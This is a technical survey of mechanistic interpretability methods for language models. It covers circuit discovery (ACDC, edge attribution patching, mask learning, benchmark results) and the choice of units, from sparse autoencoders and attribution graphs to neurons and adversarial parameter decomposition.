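1. Choose a task, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ.
2. Start with the whole graph and go through its components from the output back to the input.
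3. At each component, take one incoming connection, replace its signal with the value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
4. Measure how far the prediction is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat until every connection has had its turn.

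A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which were in the manual circuit, and found all of that circuit's five component types.

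Because each removal is permanent, the order in which ACDC tests components matters. If either of two heads is enough for the task, cutting off the first one tested changes nothing, so ACDC discards it and keeps the other, which is now necessary. The order did affect the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. The choice of replacement value mattered even more. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

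ACDC automates only the search. People still choose the task, the score and the units, and work out what the remaining components do.

### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC needs about one run of the model per connection, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It uses gradients, which measure how quickly the score would change if an activation changed slightly. A single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the gradient for every activation.

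Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to connections and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). If a connection carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the score $L$ from patching it is

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

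If the signal is a single number that falls from 5 to 2, and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in the signal, the estimate is (2 − 5) × 0.4 = −1.2. EAP computes this estimate for every connection, averages over prompts, and keeps the *k* connections with the largest absolute values. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, regardless of the number of connections.

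Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, judging both against circuits that people had found by hand, which they acknowledged are an imperfect standard. EAP did better on two of the tasks. However, in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates for individual connections correlated only weakly with the effects measured by exact patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Rough estimates can still separate the few important connections from the rest, and Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the connections that remained.

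The estimates go wrong because a gradient describes only small changes, whereas patching can change an activation a lot. Suppose the score equals a signal's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger value. Patching the signal from 3 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP assigns the connection no importance.

EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and two colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this error by averaging the gradient at *m* points between the corrupted and clean values. The formula in Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, amounts to

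$$\Delta_e^{\text{IG}} L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \right|_{e \,=\, e_{\text{corr}} + \frac{i}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}$$

With five points, the signals in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the lowest and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. More points would bring the estimate closer to the true value of −1. A common version moves the input embeddings along the path and recomputes the rest of the network at each point, which takes about *m* times as much computation as EAP.

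EAP-IG is the recommended default in the software library that Seth and colleagues released. It is fast, but the circuits it finds can lose much of the model's accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with ACDC on circuits of the same size and found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. One possible reason is that EAP-IG scores every connection with the rest of the network intact, whereas ACDC tests each connection with the previously removed ones left out.

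### Learning which connections to keep

A third approach trains a mask, which gives each connection a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the connection carries its clean signal, at 0 it carries the corrupted one, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together while the model's own weights stay fixed. A typical training objective is to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_e \alpha_e$$

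where $\alpha_e$ is the mask value of connection $e$. The first term keeps the predictions close to the full model's, and the second pushes the mask values towards zero. After training, researchers round each value to 0 or 1 to get a circuit.

Researchers had used masks to study and shrink networks well before ACDC. Edge Pruning, from Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues in 2024, applies them to the connections of a transformer. It draws the mask values at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, so rounding them changes the network less. DiscoGP, from the same year, learns masks over the connections and the individual weights together.

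A mask changes many connections in the same run, so training can account for how they interact. But according to Arora and colleagues, mask training is often unstable and needs careful tuning of the penalty $\lambda$. Each value of $\lambda$ also gives a circuit of only one size, so comparing circuits of different sizes requires retraining for each.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

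By 2025 there were many methods, but researchers had tested them on different tasks with different metrics. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track has four tasks: the name task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Entrants upload their circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on prompts the entrants have not seen.

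The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. For each size, it gives every connection outside the circuit its value from a different input and measures faithfulness, here on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the connections, the two summary scores are

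$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from the model's own behaviour in either direction, and 0 is best. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Circuits with three times the model's logit difference over half the range of sizes, and the same logit difference as the model over the rest, would have a better CPR of 2 but a worse CMD of 1.

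Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help with a task and CMD for explaining the whole mechanism, including parts that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can give a method a worse score for finding these harmful parts. When parts are ranked by absolute importance, the harmful ones enter the circuit early and lower its performance on the task below the full model's.

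EAP-IG had the best average on both scores in the original comparison. Its CMD on the name task was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits, and its CMD on the harder science questions was 0.22. Exact patching of single connections had a CMD of 0.02 for the name task in GPT-2 small, but did surprisingly badly in the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with a CMD of 0.49. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task, and exact patching ranked the true connections worse than chance. They suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because exact patching is so slow, and also that the effect of ablating connections separately may not predict the effect of ablating them together.

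*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight further methods entered in a competition based on the benchmark later that year. One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch, then averaged the resulting scores with those of three versions of EAP. This gave a CPR of 2.43 for the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team found that some connections seemed to help on some prompts and hurt on others, so it resampled the training prompts and discarded the connections whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but the method did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1.

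Better gradient rules have also helped. One such method, RelP, changes how the backward pass treats some of the network's non-linear operations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

### Matryoshka Attribution

As of September 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard was Matryoshka Attribution, by Arora and colleagues at Stanford. It learns a single ranking from which researchers can take a circuit of any size, instead of training a new mask for each size. The smaller circuits are nested inside the larger ones, like Russian dolls.

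Each component $H$ has a score $s_H$, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method draws a random size $k$ and sets the mask to

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$$

where the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$. It then runs the model with the mask, as in the methods above, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. Since the size changes from step to step, a component gets a high score only if it is useful in circuits of many sizes. There is no sparsity penalty to tune, because the random size already limits how much of the network can stay on.

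Matryoshka Attribution has an average CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the runner-up ranges from 46% to 343%, depending on the model and task. But a circuit that matched the model perfectly would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the method's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They seem to leave out components that suppress the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

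Arora and colleagues discuss this flaw and add that CPR depends mostly on large circuits, since half of its range covers circuits with more than 50% of the connections. A random ranking collects about 0.25 in that half just because the circuit eventually includes every connection. They therefore also measured how often a circuit scores the right answer higher than the alternative, giving more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method either beat a version of integrated gradients or came close behind it, so its advantage is much smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

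A ranking from one task sometimes worked on another. In Llama 3.1, the same two attention heads ranked high for subtraction, addition and a task about months.

### JuntaLearner: scoring sets of components

The methods so far mostly look for components that are enough to produce a behaviour. JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues released in October 2026, looks for components whose removal would destroy the behaviour. It therefore has to account for backup components that take over after an ablation.

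Its solution is to patch a set of components $M$ while pinning some of the later components, called witnesses, to their clean values. If $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $Y$ the logit difference, the effect of $M$ with witnesses $W$ is

$$\text{effect} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Both terms hold the witnesses at $W(a)$, so the witnesses can't compensate for the damage. Nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so the method averages over random choices of witnesses. It ranked the main name movers in GPT-2 small above their backups, after the plain breaking test had ranked them lower.

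Scoring every set would again take too long, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every attention head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it. All the numbers start equal.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and take the *k* highest heads as the set to patch. Draw several sets in this way.
3. For each set, pick witnesses at random from the components downstream of it. The share to pin is a setting, and can be zero.
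4. Measure the effect of patching each set, and use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that make the effect larger.
5. Reduce *k* in stages as training goes on. Large sets can catch a main head and its backup together, and small ones help to tell the members of a set apart.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded throughout training.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also introduced two scores to supplement faithfulness. One, "kill", measures necessity, or how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers patch the circuit and let everything else change in response. The score is 1 if patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate head. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 with every head patched and 0 with only the circuit patched, the kill score is 0.5.

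A circuit could have a high kill score just because the model needs its heads for every task, so the "net" score subtracts the average damage to other tasks. For example, a circuit with a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.3 on the others has a net score of 0.6. To summarise each score across circuit sizes, the researchers average it on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% of the heads counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. They cap scores at 1.

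They tested five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1, with these average results:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
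| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The top row makes JuntaLearner look better than it is, because the researchers chose the best-scoring settings for each task and measure. With one setting per model, it does only slightly better than exact patching, though much better than the gradient methods. Its main advantage over exact patching is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. In the two smaller models, however, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

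Pinning helped less than one would expect from the name movers. Pinning every eligible component lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1. In Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every score in all three models compared with training on single heads. Patching a main head and its backup together already shows what they do jointly, so pinning the backup may add little.

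On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka Attribution on kill and net. It also stayed much closer to the model's own behaviour, with an average CMD of about 0.24 against 0.92. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR, mostly because it overshot the model, but its small circuits also recovered the behaviour better. These results fit how the two methods train, since Matryoshka Attribution patches everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself. Switching a behaviour off may therefore require a different list of components from reproducing it.

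### Reusing what earlier searches learned

All of these methods start from scratch for every task. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single program to prune GPT-2 small for many tasks, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The program starts with the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut all the outgoing connections of one component, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, but falls sharply if the circuit's predictions drift too far from the full model's.

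Khadka trained the program on four variants each of the name task, the greater-than task and a Python documentation task. He then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Earlier researchers had studied the circuits for six of these behaviours, and the program kept 42 of the 44 heads they had identified. But its circuits were large, with between 480 and 1,175 connections, which makes this result less impressive. A little extra training on each new behaviour reduced them to between 290 and 700 connections. Khadka says the program still doesn't match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or the computation required.

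In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network on examples of correct circuits. Their network takes in the graph of a transformer, with its activations and gradients, and predicts which connections belong to the circuit. On 16 cases kept out of training, it ranked a true connection above a false one about 95% of the time in the median case. The figure fell only to about 93% when they stopped the network from passing information between connections, so most of its success came from information about each connection on its own. A mask-based method trained afresh on each case did just as well.

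This experiment used small transformers that researchers had trained to contain known circuits. Researchers have no established way to prove which circuit is correct in an ordinary language model, so the training examples this approach needs do not exist.

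## What units should a network be divided into?

The circuit for the name task is a list of attention heads. The transformer's designers fixed those units before training, and nothing in training forces functions and heads to match one to one. Most of the name movers in GPT-2 small also help continue repeated random sequences, so the label "name mover" describes only part of what they do.

A single function can also be spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with four layers of six attention heads. In layer 1, counting from zero, one head gave most of its attention to the previous token and would usually be called a "previous token head". But other heads in the layer also attended strongly to recent tokens, using the same two small pieces of the layer's weights. When the researchers removed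 this pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all of these heads. A circuit made of heads would either count this one function as several parts or include only the strongest head.

Researchers have therefore looked for units that match a network's functions more closely. The main candidates are learned features, single neurons and pieces of the weight matrices.

### Superposition

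For years, most researchers thought MLP neurons were poor units because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' representations overlap.

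Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0) \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When only A is present, the two activations are (1, 0). A later layer can check for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If the later layer turns negative values into zero, as many networks do, it detects only A. It detects B or C in the same way when only that feature is present, so two neurons have stored three features.

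This works badly when features occur together. A and B add up to (0.5, 0.87), so each registers at only half strength, and all three add up to (0, 0). Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present at the same time. Vectors with more dimensions have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than they do in two dimensions.

The second neuron in this example has an activation of 0.87 for B, −0.87 for C and 0 for A. A researcher who studied only this neuron would find that it responds to two unrelated things. The directions of B and C each have a simple meaning, but neither lines up with a neuron.

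### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each entry of $f$ is either zero or a positive number giving the strength of one feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training minimises

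$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to the original. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder that had learned the three directions would represent (0.5, 0.87) as A and B, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary had room for a fourth direction, it could represent the same vector as one feature, "A and B together", for a penalty of only λ. The objective favors the combined feature even if the model itself has no such feature.

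A similar incentive leads to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, the dictionary could contain a separate feature for every training example, which would amount to memorising the data. The reconstruction is also never exact, and the missing part is a serious obstacle to decompiling the whole model.

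Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most and the output tokens it promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show how this can mislead. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to be about the word "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature connected mainly to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

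They then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the text that activated each feature. Adding the later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the promoted tokens as well improved it to 0.355. The usual way of labelling features was barely better than chance at identifying the one with a causal effect, though ten groups is a small sample and the researchers chose them to be hard.

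A readable feature also doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses reports that sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

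### Attribution graphs

To follow a computation from layer to layer, researchers use a relative of the autoencoder known as a transcoder. It predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features stand in for the computation and not just for the activations. In the version that nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses, the strength of feature $f$ at token $t$ is

$$a_{t,f} = \max(0,\ x_t \cdot e_f + c_f)$$

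where $e_f$ is the direction the feature reads from and $c_f$ is a constant. Each feature also has a direction that it writes to.

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 and applied them to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To make a graph, they:

1. Train transcoders whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and every later one.
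2. Swap these features in for the model's MLP layers, which gives a replacement model.
3. Run the original model on one prompt and fix the replacement model's attention patterns at their values from that run. At each layer and position, add an error term that makes up the difference between the features' output and the real one.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns and the model's normalisation fixed, this is the feature's strength multiplied by a constant.
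5. Draw the features as nodes and the contributions as edges, then prune those that matter little for the answer.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

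The graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because step 3 copies the attention patterns from the original run. If a task depends mainly on finding the right earlier word, the graph shows that information arrived from that word but not why the head attended to it. nuppal's project tries to explain this in GPT-2 with separate transcoders for queries and keys. The graphs also contain error terms, which affect the answer but have no description.

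Each graph also covers only one prompt. Reading the weights between features directly would give a more general account, but superposition makes these weights misleading. In the two-neuron example, a later unit that checks for C receives −0.5 whenever A is present, even if A and C are unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features connected pairs that were never active together over millions of tokens.

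Bushnaq and colleagues, who use attribution graphs themselves, add that nobody can compute a model's output from the graph alone. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them. They also object to replacement models, because a network with a different architecture may learn to produce the same outputs through different computations.

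### The return to neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so studying them doesn't require replacing any part of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research lab Transluce, found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons carried out single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

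In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car from this combination, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it.

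He also blames the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he and Olah first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With architectural improvements that other researchers later developed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were interpretable, though the model's size and training data were unchanged.

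According to Cammarata, most of the remaining messy neurons come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect a wider range of inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Some of the difference may come from how researchers count, since Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how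 many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. According to Africa's summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), layers that Cammarata squeezed down to very few neurons stayed readable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of the model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%.

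They then traced what fed into each neuron and what used its output, and grouped its activations by the job they performed. Most neurons had a single job or one that far outweighed the rest. Earlier researchers had mostly looked instead at whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate against random text, which is an easy test because most random text is unrelated to a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron's activation token by token from its description. Simulating strong activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything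 in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) answered some older objections to using neurons as units in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published the same month. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

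Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This counts against another objection, that the same direction might mean different things at different depths, so researchers would have to interpret each layer separately. They also confirmed that facts are spread over many neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, however. A companion post uses neurons to study what happens when developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge.

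These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so it has to compress more, and because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons may be readable even though the vectors passed between them are not.

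### Objections to the neuron basis

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With one line of description each and 40 lines to a page, the explanation of a single prediction would fill about 7,000 pages.

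The original figure also omits Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their procedure when the count includes the shared expert. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, still well above 7.8%.

Choosing a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that units in twelve such models tended to respond to one concept at a time, and that this tendency was stronger when the model used fewer experts at once. This may be partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model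 Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

The results may also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a main reason to study a model's mechanisms is to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), or on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

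Even a perfect description of every neuron would not explain a complex behaviour. Someone who knows that one neuron adds "John" and another responds to the Titanic still has to work out how thousands of such contributions combine into a plan or a refusal. The published neuron circuits mostly concern single facts or grammatical choices, and describing neurons leaves out the attention layers. Cammarata presents his case for clean networks as a working hypothesis.

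### Parameter decomposition

Features and neurons describe activations, the results of a network's computation, while parameter decomposition divides the weights that produce them. In May 2026, Goodfire's *Paper Summary* introduced the latest version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model with 67 million parameters.

VPD starts by writing each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

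$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece $U_c V_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $V_c$, its read direction, and adds that multiple of $U_c$, its write direction, to the output. If the activations are at right angles to $V_c$, the piece does nothing. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The rest of the method works as follows:

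1. A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts a causal importance $g$ for every piece at every position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing the piece should not change the output, and 1 means that the piece must stay.
2. Multiply each piece by a mask value between $g$ and 1. An important piece stays at full strength, while an unimportant one may be on, off or anywhere in between. The remainder always counts as unimportant.
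3. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones.
4. Do this with random mask values, and also with values that an adversary chooses. The adversary uses gradients to search for the combination of unimportant pieces that does the most damage.
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce the divergence, with a penalty on the total importance so that few pieces matter on any one input. An extra penalty on pieces that matter often discourages the method from merging two unrelated jobs into one piece.

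The adversary matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the unimportant pieces together could label both unimportant. The adversary can remove just one of them, which shifts the logit by 5 and exposes the mistake.

The check also keeps the method from producing pieces that don't exist in the model. Without it, the decomposition could create a separate piece for every training example and switch on only that piece when the example appears. This would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about how the model works. Under VPD, the pieces for other examples may also be on, which would ruin the output.

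Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding those that translate between tokens and vectors, and it used 9,972. On average, 205 pieces mattered at each position, about 2% of those in use. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with limits from half to four times as large, the number of pieces in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries still used nearly all their features. This suggests that VPD largely avoids feature splitting.

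Many of the pieces have simple roles. In layer 1, one is active on the word "it", another on newlines, and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Together, a query piece for forms of "to be" and a key piece for "it" detect phrases such as "it is". When a language model had to pick the odd one out from a set of examples, it did about as well with VPD's pieces as with standard transcoder features, once the researchers ignored very small importance values. Some pieces remain hard to interpret, including one that is active on both female names and scientific text.

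The decomposition loses some of the model's performance. Running only the pieces predicted to have some importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece does only one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with an "o" after any colon used as eyes. They couldn't make it put an "o" after every colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

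The decomposition contained six pieces in the layer 2 MLP that were active almost only on the first symbol of an emoticon. The researchers picked one, kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o":

$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha \frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right) V_c^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this piece's dot product with the activations is negative on emoticons. The edit worked as intended without further training.

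For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, small additions to a weight matrix that developers often use to change a model's behaviour. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the tokens around the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the model's other predictions more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers call their example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. The edit is evidence that this piece does what its label describes, but it doesn't establish that most behaviours have such a piece.

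### Subnetworks for single tasks

VPD divides the whole model into pieces without starting from any task, but it also provides small subnetworks for particular tasks. Training penalises every piece that matters on an input, so each prediction depends on only a small share of the pieces. To study a task, researchers can look up the pieces that matter on its inputs instead of starting a new search.

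The adversarial check should also let explanations of different inputs be combined. If $S_1$ is the set of pieces that matter on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ is the set for $x_2$, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the model's output on $x$ with only the pieces in $S$ switched on. The added pieces count as unimportant on $x_1$, so they may be on or off. In principle, researchers could explain one prompt at a time, merge the results into an account of a task, and continue until they had covered the whole model. Circuits from separate searches carry no such guarantee.

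Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The pieces that matter on a prompt usually number in the hundreds, because they contribute to every prediction at every position. The researchers therefore trained new importance values for this one prediction, once with the adversary and once without:

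| Subnetwork for "her" | Pieces | Probability with the other pieces off | Probability under the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Found without it | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

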